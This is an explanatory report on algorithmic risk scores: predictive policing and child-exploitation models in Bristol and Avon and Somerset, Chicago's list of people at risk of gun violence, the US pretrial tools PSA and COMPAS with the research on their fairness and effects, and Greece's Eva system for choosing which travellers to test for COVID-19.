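The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated audit had kept producing figures from an old file nobody had deleted. If so, the model's errors affected no one, and the force was right not to use it. The reply also limits what can be concluded from Eticas's wider finding, because the data mix live and abandoned models, so it is unclear how many of the poor scores ever reached an officer.

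The Offender Management App is in use, and audit data from July 2025 indicate that its model identifies one in three of the people who actually offend (a recall of about 33 per cent) and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend (a precision of about 75 per cent). If 900 people in the app went on to offend, for example, the model would flag 300 of them and miss 600, and it would also flag 100 people who did not offend. Because the model misses most of the people who offend, officers should not take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

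Even the precision figure may overstate the model's performance. Officers who watch flagged people more closely will probably detect more of their offences, which would raise precision without any improvement in the model.

The inputs also depend on police activity. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025) lists the 91 variables in a related model for violent offenders. Each variable counts how often the police named a person as the offender in one of 13 types of crime within some part of the last two years. Being named as the offender is a weaker standard than being convicted.

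The force says that none of its models calculates the probability that someone will commit a crime, and that the scores only aid professional judgement. But the audit tests the scores against later offending, and officers are likely to read them as predictions of it. If a score of 70 does not correspond to a stated probability, nobody can check its calibration, and officers have to guess how much risk it indicates.

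### Who could check or challenge a score

The force's ethics committee discussed predictive analytics in March 2016. It warned of bias and advised the force to tell the public how and why it was using such methods. Records disclosed to reporters suggest that the committee did not return to the subject after 2017. The force's website describes a separate data science ethics group that reviews every project. A spokesperson told WIRED that this group had never met because no model had raised a potential ethical issue, which implies that someone outside the group had made that judgement.

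As evidence on bias, the force supplied a screenshot of an app that compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this does not test for discrimination. For example, if one group offends less often than another but has the same average score, the model overstates that group's risk. A proper test would compare error rates between groups.

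Some controls worked. Avon and Somerset Police's *DPIAs Qlik App* (2024) records that a data protection officer refused to approve a proposed "Potential Offenders Dashboard" and that the force did not build it. It also includes a signed privacy risk assessment for the Offender Management App. But the Early Intervention App went into use without a completed assessment. The force called this an oversight in 2025 and cut the number of users to a minimum.

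Neither the council nor the police could produce records of why they had abandoned the exploitation models. In July 2025 the Information Commissioner found that the force had broken freedom of information law by failing to answer parts of a request about its reoffending model (ICO, *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary*, 2025).

John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, learned of the Offender Management App in 2023 and suspected that he was in it. A court had convicted him of assault after he struck an officer at a protest in 2017, although the officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident. In early 2024 Pegram asked the police how they were using his data, and they refused to say. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was in the app. In 2025, more than a year after his request, they told him that he had a profile but no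 score, because they had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. In July 2025 his lawyers told the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge, and by June 2026 he still did not know what else the app held about him.

Parents face a further obstacle when they request their child's data. The Bristol Cable reported on a mother whose 14-year-old son was assaulted outside his school in 2025. Police then referred him to social services as being at risk of exploitation. When she asked the council for his data, it required the boy to send his consent from his school email account. The exploitation models had closed by then, so there is no reason to think a score prompted the referral, but a family with a wrong score would have had to use the same procedure.

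### The officials' defence

Davies argues that the database helped staff understand children at risk better and faster. Social Finance's review supports this, finding that shared information could lead to timelier responses. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* cites the same review as evidence of savings in staff time but omits its criticism of the risk scores. These benefits come from putting records in one place, and an agency can have them without scoring anyone. The council has largely done this, keeping the database and one predictive model, which flags pupils likely to be out of education, work and training after school.

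Davies also says the exploitation scores can have done little harm, because staff did not understand them, value them or use them to support their judgements. If he is right, the models can have done little good either. His account also seems inconsistent with the 2019 award application, in which his team credited the risk scores with "a key role" in directing support to families, at a time when 243 cases went to key workers. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Staff may have trusted them more in the early years than after the data changed. Nobody can trace the children concerned, because there are no records of who acted on a score.

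Avon and Somerset Police defends its models by saying that officers make the final decision and that the force updates or turns off models that perform badly. By June 2026 it was looking for an independent party to review the models.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago had already tried scoring people for their own protection, and in that case researchers measured what happened to them. In a 2013 pilot, the police department made a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of gun violence. The model used arrest records, particularly whether people had been arrested alongside someone who later became a homicide victim. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange preventive contact.

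RAND's evaluation, *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings, and found that commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names.

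The comparison was not randomised, and shootings among 426 people are so rare that a modest protective effect could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the arrest finding matches a fear Davies heard from Bristol residents, who accepted their data being used to support them but not against them. Bristol's scores went to both social workers and police, and no comparable study has looked at what happened to the children. Chicago scored hundreds of thousands of people before it dropped the programme in 2019.

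### PoliceAI and the promise of testing

On 10 June 2026 the UK government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that will develop AI tools and spread them to the 43 police forces of England and Wales. It has £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police, hosts the centre. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset when the force expanded its predictive work. He has said he wants to test tools rigorously and then spread the ones that work.

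In *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), the National Police Chiefs' Council promised in January that only tools meeting strict standards would go to all forces. The government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, adds that models will be independently tested for accuracy and bias, and that the first version of a public register of police AI tools will appear by the autumn. These promises address several of the failings in Bristol. With a register, Pegram would have known that the app existed, and an outside tester would have needed the code and variables that Social Finance could not find.

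The government says that the tests will build on those for live facial recognition, but that method will not transfer easily to scores for people. A tester can establish at once whether two photographs show the same person, but has to wait months to learn whether someone offends, and may never learn whether a child was exploited. A single test before launch would also have missed what went wrong in Bristol, where the data changed after the model was in use. PoliceAI would have to repeat its tests whenever a force changed a model's inputs. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that the government's drive to cut police paperwork could also leave forces with poorer records to feed into their models.

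Accuracy tests cannot show whether a tool makes anyone safer, which was the question RAND asked in Chicago. On 25 November 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies are delivering their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

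## Risk scores for detention before trial in the United States

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant, who has not yet been found guilty, goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as electronic monitoring, require a cash deposit known as bail, or order detention. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have caused no trouble or by freeing someone who then commits a crime.

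In many places the judge also sees a risk score. American courts record bail decisions, missed hearings and new charges, whereas Bristol's agencies kept almost no record of what officials did with their scores. Researchers have used the court records to study whether scores change decisions and whether those changes do any good.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score developed by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the full formula. Software adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. It uses a different set of points to estimate how likely each of three outcomes is before the case ends: a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

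| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour (minor) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony (serious) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
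| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, a score of 1 means 0 points, a 2 means 1 or 2 points, a 3 means 3 or 4 points, and so on up to a 6, which means 9 or more. Four or more points for violence produce a "violence flag".

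For example, a 22-year-old arrested for theft has another charge pending, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. On the new-arrest scale, the defendant gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 gives a score of 5. A 23-year-old with the same record would have 5 points and a score of 4. On the missed-hearing scale, the 22-year-old has 4 points, which gives a score of 4. The defendant also has 2 violence points, too few for a flag.

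The designers derived the points from past cases and did not use race or gender. A pending charge adds more points to the new-arrest total than any other single fact, although no court has ruled on the charge. Pending charges may well predict new arrests, but both depend partly on where police patrol, as recorded crime does.

A judge cannot tell from a score of 5 what share of defendants with that score are later arrested again, and the share can differ between counties. Local studies can measure it. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), for example, examined how the scores performed in 4,570 cases in one South Dakota county, with separate analyses by race and gender.

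### From three scores to a recommendation

Before a county starts using the PSA, its officials must draw up a table matching each combination of scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this the Release Conditions Matrix. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), the court, prosecutors and public defenders choose its contents together, and their choices usually reflect local policy goals, state law and the money available for supervision. The type of charge or a violence flag can also change the recommendation.

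The 22-year-old in the example would therefore have the same scores everywhere, but one county might recommend release with monitoring and another cash bail. The scores estimate risk, and each county uses its matrix to set how much risk is acceptable. A judge may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

The publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, also sets rules for the report that goes to the judge. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating scores by hand, because staff make mistakes, and from merging the three scores into one. Each report must show the result for all nine factors. A defence lawyer who notices that a conviction belongs to somebody else can point out the error and calculate the correct score on paper.

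### COMPAS and the ProPublica investigation

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product developed by equivant, formerly called Northpointe. It rates people from 1 to 10 on several scales, using criminal records and a questionnaire. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the scores came from 137 questions. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a later article by other critics, objected that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Outsiders cannot check this against the formula because equivant keeps it secret.

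ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They could follow 7,214 defendants for two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

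| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Precision of a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded in May 2016 that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The share of reoffenders who had a low score is the false negative rate, which equals one minus recall.

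Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and that its score did. Black and white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica accepted that the rates were similar, at about 60 per cent for both groups, but answered that the mistakes among the other 40 per cent fell mainly on Black defendants.

Critics also questioned the method. Some thought the cut-off was too low, but the gap in false positives remains when only scores of 8 or more count as high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders whom it could not follow for a full two years, while dropping comparable people who did not reoffend. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45 to 36 per cent but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main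 finding stands. If those error rates stay as they were, precision, the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended, falls from 61 to about 52 per cent for defendants as a whole.

### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures could be right, and that no redesign could satisfy both. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any test:

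FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. *p* is the base rate, here the share of a group that reoffends. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

For example, if the base rate is 50 per cent, 500 out of 1,000 people reoffend. A score with a false negative rate of 35 per cent correctly flags 65 per cent of them, or 325 people. If its precision is 60 per cent, two flags are wrong for every three that are right, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore about 43 per cent.

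In a second group of 1,000, the base rate is 30 per cent and everything else is the same. The score flags 195 of the 300 people who reoffend and 130 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 19 per cent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

Equalising the error rates would leave precision unequal. If a designer lowered the first group's false positive rate to 19 per cent and kept its false negative rate at 35 per cent, precision in that group would rise to 78 per cent, while in the second group it would still be 60 per cent. A judge who treated every flag alike would then be wrong about 22 per cent of flagged people in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. Precision and error rates could both be equal only if the groups had the same base rate or the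 predictor were perfect.

Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives all of them a harsher penalty. The group with more false positives is then treated more harshly on average, even among people who would not reoffend. This is a reason to prefer ProPublica's measure when a high score leads to jail, but a weaker one when it leads to an offer of treatment. Precision still matters to the judge, who sees only the score and must decide how much weight to give it.

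The equation also takes the base rates as given, and in Broward County these were rates of new arrest. If police arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent came from policing, and equal precision would not show that people who behaved alike received the same scores.

### Large gains in a simulation, small ones in Kentucky

The COMPAS dispute was about forecasts, but a judge decides whether a defendant goes to jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated what would happen if a machine learning model made that decision in New York City. To deal with selective labels, they relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing more people than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose whom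 else to detain, and compared the outcome with the record of stricter judges.

In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant missing a court date, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The figures assume that the model decides every case.

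A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail but left the decision to them. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges gradually returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also increased. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention. The law was a broad reform, so the score may not account for everything that changed in 2011, but the results were still far from those of the simulation.

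In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a stronger response in the same state. Kentucky's judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed their decisions even when the predicted risk was the same. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

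The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Albright's figure covers the type of bail set in borderline cases, which are only some of the total, while Stevenson counted releases among all defendants. If a judge stops requiring cash bail from a defendant who would have paid it, the decision is more lenient but the number of people in jail stays the same.

Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can point out that the recommendation was to release. Evidence from elections is consistent with this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. Misconduct by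 defendants hardly changed. Some judges may instead worry about relying on scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

These incentives help to explain why a simulated gain can vanish. Suppose a model finds 100 defendants in jail who would be safe to release and 100 at liberty who are riskier. Swapping them would reduce crime without changing the jail population. If judges detain all of the riskier group but release only half of the safer one, the jail population rises by 50. If they ignore the model, nothing changes. Judges may also care about things that the simulation ignored, such as the seriousness of the charge or a victim's fear, so a decision that looks like an error when measured by missed court dates may serve another purpose.

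### When judges depart from the recommendation

Judges often depart from advice, whether or not it comes from a formula. In litigation over bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had rejected up to 66 per cent of the pretrial services department's recommendations for release, according to Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Such overrides could improve decisions if judges know things about a defendant that are not in the database.

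Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail decisions in an American city. The records date from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Their method also uses differences between lenient and strict judges.

One study found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Removing discretion from all judges would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make those of the best judges worse. To identify the best judges, a court would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out.

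### The randomised trial in Dane County

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says that using the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements" is associated with better outcomes. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of the PSA alone. Kosuke Imai's team describes the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. Prosecutors did not know the upcoming numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. Cases entered the experiment over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

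The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases and compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. Their counts give these figures:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
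| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the score influenced decisions. But the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail barely changed. The judge's error rate did not improve. An error meant giving a signature bond to someone who then missed a hearing or was arrested again, or requiring cash from someone who would have avoided both on a signature bond. The 2020 analysis had also found little overall effect, with tentative signs that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men.

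The trial may have understated the effect, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases can learn which facts raise the score and use that knowledge in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect could change if the same cases were divided differently among judges.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA alone would have had a significantly higher error rate than the judge for missed hearings and violent arrests, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who posed no problem. A large language model they tested in 2024 also did worse than the judge.

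This seems to contradict the finding that most judges make things worse when they override an algorithm. The studies covered different places and decisions, and they may have measured different things. The Dane County comparison counts an unnecessary demand for cash as heavily as a missed hearing or a new arrest, so a rule that requires cash in over a third of cases will do badly if most defendants would attend their hearings and avoid arrest, even if it ranks them well by risk. The county could make the recommendations more lenient by changing its matrix, without changing the scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against replacing judges' decisions with Dane County's recommendations as they stood, but weaker evidence that judges are better than the PSA at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

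### A secret score in court: State v. Loomis

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS concerned a sentence, not detention before trial. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report in which Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. Loomis received a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

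Loomis argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the appeal. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as his number of previous arrests (12). He could have challenged any answers that were wrong.

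This reply covers errors in the data but not in the formula. Loomis could dispute the number of arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest added to his score or whether that weight was justified. A defendant with a PSA report can work out by hand how much each factor added to the score, and can at least argue about whether the weight is justified.

The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised the possibility of racial bias, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and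 that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

The restrictions are hard to enforce. The trial judge had cited the score as a reason for refusing probation but later said the sentence would have been the same without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge could say the same, and no one could test whether it was true. The warnings may encourage caution, but a judge who reads that a score might be biased still does not know how much to adjust it.

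Two justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She cited a study in which four facts about a prisoner predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

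The Wisconsin ruling requires an explanation from the judge but nothing from the company that wrote the formula. The PSA avoids this problem because its formula is public, but the county's matrix can influence a bail recommendation just as much. A defendant can ask a higher court to review the judge's decision, but the officials who decided that a score of 5 should mean cash bail are not at the hearing to defend that choice.

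## Choosing which travellers to test for COVID-19 in Greece

Border officials who screen for a disease find out only whether the travellers they test are infected, much as a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In 2020 Greece used a system called Eva, which reduced this problem by giving some of the tests to groups of travellers about whom officials had little data.

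Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020. Proto Thema's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) reports that Kimon Drakopoulos of the University of Southern California had e-mailed the prime minister to offer help and received a reply within hours. Drakopoulos and three colleagues volunteered to design Eva, a system for choosing which travellers to test, and the government ran it at all 40 airports, seaports and land crossings from 6 August to the end of October. Eva was designed to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible over the whole season. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, Nature, 2021) describes and evaluates the algorithm.

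### Too few tests and late results

In August and September about 42,000 households a day filed a travel form, and Greece could test about one in six of those that arrived. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain and set up, so the government hired 32 existing laboratories instead. Each port could send samples only to nearby laboratories, so each port had its own daily testing limit, and travellers of some nationalities arrived at only a few ports.

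Test results took 24 to 48 hours. Remote ports lacked a reliable internet connection, so each morning the program had to choose everyone who would be tested that day. On a Wednesday morning, it might still be missing many results from Monday and Tuesday.

Infections were also rare. About 2 in every 1,000 tests came back positive, so some 5,400 tests a day found about 11 infected travellers.

### From a travel form to an estimate

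One member of each household completed the form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the household's country and region of origin and his or her own age group and sex. Combining all the answers would have produced more than 500,000 groups, most with no test results, so the team began with one type of traveller per country. Once a week, the program used a statistical method called LASSO regression to find regions, age groups or sexes with clearly more infections than their country's average. If Madrid stood out, for example, the program would split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid".

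The procedure picked out only a handful of regions and never an age group or sex. Bastani and colleagues think this is because the form described one person, while the household usually included people of different ages and both sexes. In practice, Eva selected people by where they came from.

The program then estimated each type's prevalence, the share of its travellers who were infected. It used only the latest 14 days of results because infection rates changed quickly. With so few tests, the share of positives was a poor estimate of prevalence. Its typical error was about 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical prevalence, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate.

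The program therefore pulled each type's figure towards the average for countries under similar travel restrictions:

estimate = (positives + *Sm*) / (tests + *S*).

Here *m* is the average prevalence in that group of countries, and *S* is the weight given to that average, measured in tests. *S* is large when the types differ little from one another. The program calculated both *m* and *S* from the test results, a method called empirical Bayes.

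Suppose type A has 2 positives in 100 tests and type B has none in 5. The raw rates are 2 per cent and zero, but five tests are too few to reveal much about B. Even if B's true prevalence were 2 per cent, all five tests would be negative nine times out of ten. If *m* is 1 per cent and *S* is 100, the estimate is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, for A and 1/105, or 0.95 per cent, for B.

### Why a type with no positives still receives tests

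A rule that ranked types by these estimates would test every traveller of type A before any of type B. If enough A travellers arrived to use up the tests, the estimate for B would stay at none in 5, and an outbreak among B travellers would go unnoticed. Statisticians describe this problem as a trade-off between exploitation (acting on present estimates) and exploration (gathering information to improve later ones).

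Eva handled the trade-off by giving each type an index, λ, which is higher than its estimated prevalence. The team adapted a published formula for what is known as an optimistic Gittins index. Rearranged, it is

λ = *p̂* + γ/(1 − γ) × E[max(*p* − λ, 0)].

The first term, *p̂*, is the estimated prevalence. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which depends on how far the true prevalence, *p*, might lie above λ, averaged over the values of *p* that are plausible given the data. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future discoveries count. Because λ appears on both sides, a computer has to search for the value that satisfies the equation.

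With γ at 0.9, A's index is about 2.4 per cent and B's is about 2.0 per cent. B gets the larger bonus, but A still ranks first. Each time the program assigns a test to A, it adds the expected result to A's record before the real one arrives, as 0.015 of a positive and 0.985 of a negative. This leaves the estimate at 1.5 per cent but reduces the uncertainty, so the index falls. After about 400 tests, A's index drops to B's level and the program starts assigning tests to B. If fewer than 400 A travellers are due that day, it runs out of them and starts on B sooner.

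The program made the same adjustment for tests still at the laboratories. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues reran the choices for 1 September 2020 without this adjustment. Without it, the program would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with an estimated 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.9 per 1,000. With the adjustment, it tested almost everyone from the riskier country and very few from the other.

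As a further safeguard, which the example leaves out, the program reduced the weight of its past evidence each morning, typically to between 10 and 50 per cent, in case prevalence had changed. The team tuned the reduction so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell a prevalence of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. When travellers of the chosen type were due at several ports, the program picked the port with the most tests left, to save tests elsewhere for rarer types.

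About 40 per cent of tests went to travellers whom a ranking by estimated prevalence alone would not have selected. The team estimated that prevalence among the people tested was about a fifth lower on the day of testing than it would have been under that ranking. Some officials at first considered these tests wasteful, but the designers persuaded them with charts showing how wide the range of plausible prevalence was for countries from which few travellers had been tested.

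### What the targeting gained

The table shows how many infected travellers Eva found for each one that another policy would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing at each port | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing in proportion to a country's published cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Testing in proportion to its published deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
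| Testing in proportion to its published share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Greece originally planned to test travellers at random, which would have needed 85 per cent more tests to match Eva in the peak season. Eva's advantage shrank in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31 per cent of them, because choosing whom to test helps less as the share tested rises.

The peak-season results are fairly reliable. The October advantage over the three rules based on published figures is much less certain, because each difference is about equal to its standard error or only slightly larger.

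Published COVID-19 figures were a poor guide to which travellers were infected at the border. Bastani and colleagues trained models on these figures to identify countries where more than 0.5 per cent of travellers were infected. Models using cases, deaths and testing data scored between 0.50 and 0.52, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Published cases typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers, and travellers could differ from the population at home. German visitors, for example, were younger than Germans as a whole. The models may also have scored poorly because they were judged against Eva's own estimates, which were uncertain for countries with few visitors.

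The evaluation does not show how much of the gain depended on the algorithm's complexity, because none of the alternatives used the results of the border tests. A simpler rule could have ranked countries by their recent results at the border and kept a fixed share of tests for random checks. The evidence supports using border results but, without a comparison with such a rule, does not show that the index was the best way to use them.

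### Estimating the results of policies nobody ran

Greece ran only Eva, so the team estimated how many positive cases alternative testing policies would have found. They used inverse propensity weighting, which scales each positive result up or down according to how likely the alternative policy would have been to test that traveller.

Suppose 1,000 people arrive from country C, and Eva tests 800 of them and finds 8 infected. Another 9,000 arrive from country D, where Eva tests 1,000 and finds 2 infected. Random testing with the same 1,800 tests would reach 18 per cent of each group. In country C, it would test 18 per cent of arrivals instead of 80, and so find 8 × 18/80 = 1.8 cases instead of 8. In country D, it would test 18 per cent instead of 11.1, and so find about 3.2 cases instead of 2. Random testing would find about 5 infected people in total, compared with Eva's 10.

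The calculation requires every type of traveller to have some chance of being tested, which the exploration tests largely ensured. It also requires the tested travellers of each type to resemble the untested ones. The Greek program picked people at random within each type and port, which supports this assumption, whereas bail decisions often break it. The researchers excluded the 0.6 per cent of arrivals whom border agents tested on their own initiative.

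Other assumptions are weaker. Many people filed a form and never travelled, so the government did not know exactly how many travellers of each type arrived. The team estimated these numbers from the share of travellers selected for testing who turned up, which would be wrong if people stayed at home to avoid a test. The method also treats arrivals as fixed, although a different policy might have attracted different visitors.

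The researchers treated each country as a single type, even where Eva had tested travellers from one risky region more heavily. This would give positives from that region too much weight in the estimate for random testing, so it probably understates Eva's advantage. A few positives from a rarely tested country can also change the total substantially, so the researchers dropped the 2.5 per cent of cases with the most extreme weights.

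All these figures count infected travellers found at the border, not infections that Greece avoided. The team that built Eva also evaluated it. Outsiders can download the code and a summary of the data, but need the civil protection ministry's permission to see the detailed records.

### Selection by place of origin

Travellers from high-prevalence countries were more likely to be tested, however careful they had been. Those selected had to isolate until their results came, and nearly all of them were healthy. This burden was much lighter than jail, but it still fell more heavily on people from some countries than others.

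Scheimer (2022), in *Smarter health*, asked Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers, about discrimination. Bastani answered that people have biases about who is dangerous that the data do not support, and that an algorithm checked against actual outcomes could reduce them. This argument is stronger here than in policing because a laboratory result does not depend on an officer's opinion of the traveller, and regular tests of every type of traveller could correct a mistaken estimate. The patrol software described earlier had no such correction. However, testing can show only that a group's average risk is higher, and people may disagree about whether that justifies treating its members differently.

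Travellers from countries on the "grey list" had to obtain a negative test before leaving home. Officials used Eva's estimates to help decide which countries to list, and usually began discussing a country when its prevalence passed 0.5 per cent. The COVID-19 taskforce took part in these decisions, and the prime minister's office reviewed them. Officials listed ten countries, and a week after listing, arrivals were on average 39 per cent lower than the team's models predicted they would have been otherwise. The team estimates that early listing kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7 per cent of those Eva found in the peak season, assuming that Greece would otherwise have acted nine days later.

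### What travellers were told and how officials replied

The government presented Eva as a complex AI model at a public briefing held by the General Secretariat for Civil Protection (2020) on 28 July 2020. Travellers received a QR code that directed them either to testing or to the exit. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found the official website unclear about how a person's countries of residence and recent travel affected whether they were tested. Knowledge Bridges, a Greek website, described Eva as combining each region's public health data with border tests, but the published method estimated prevalence from border tests alone.

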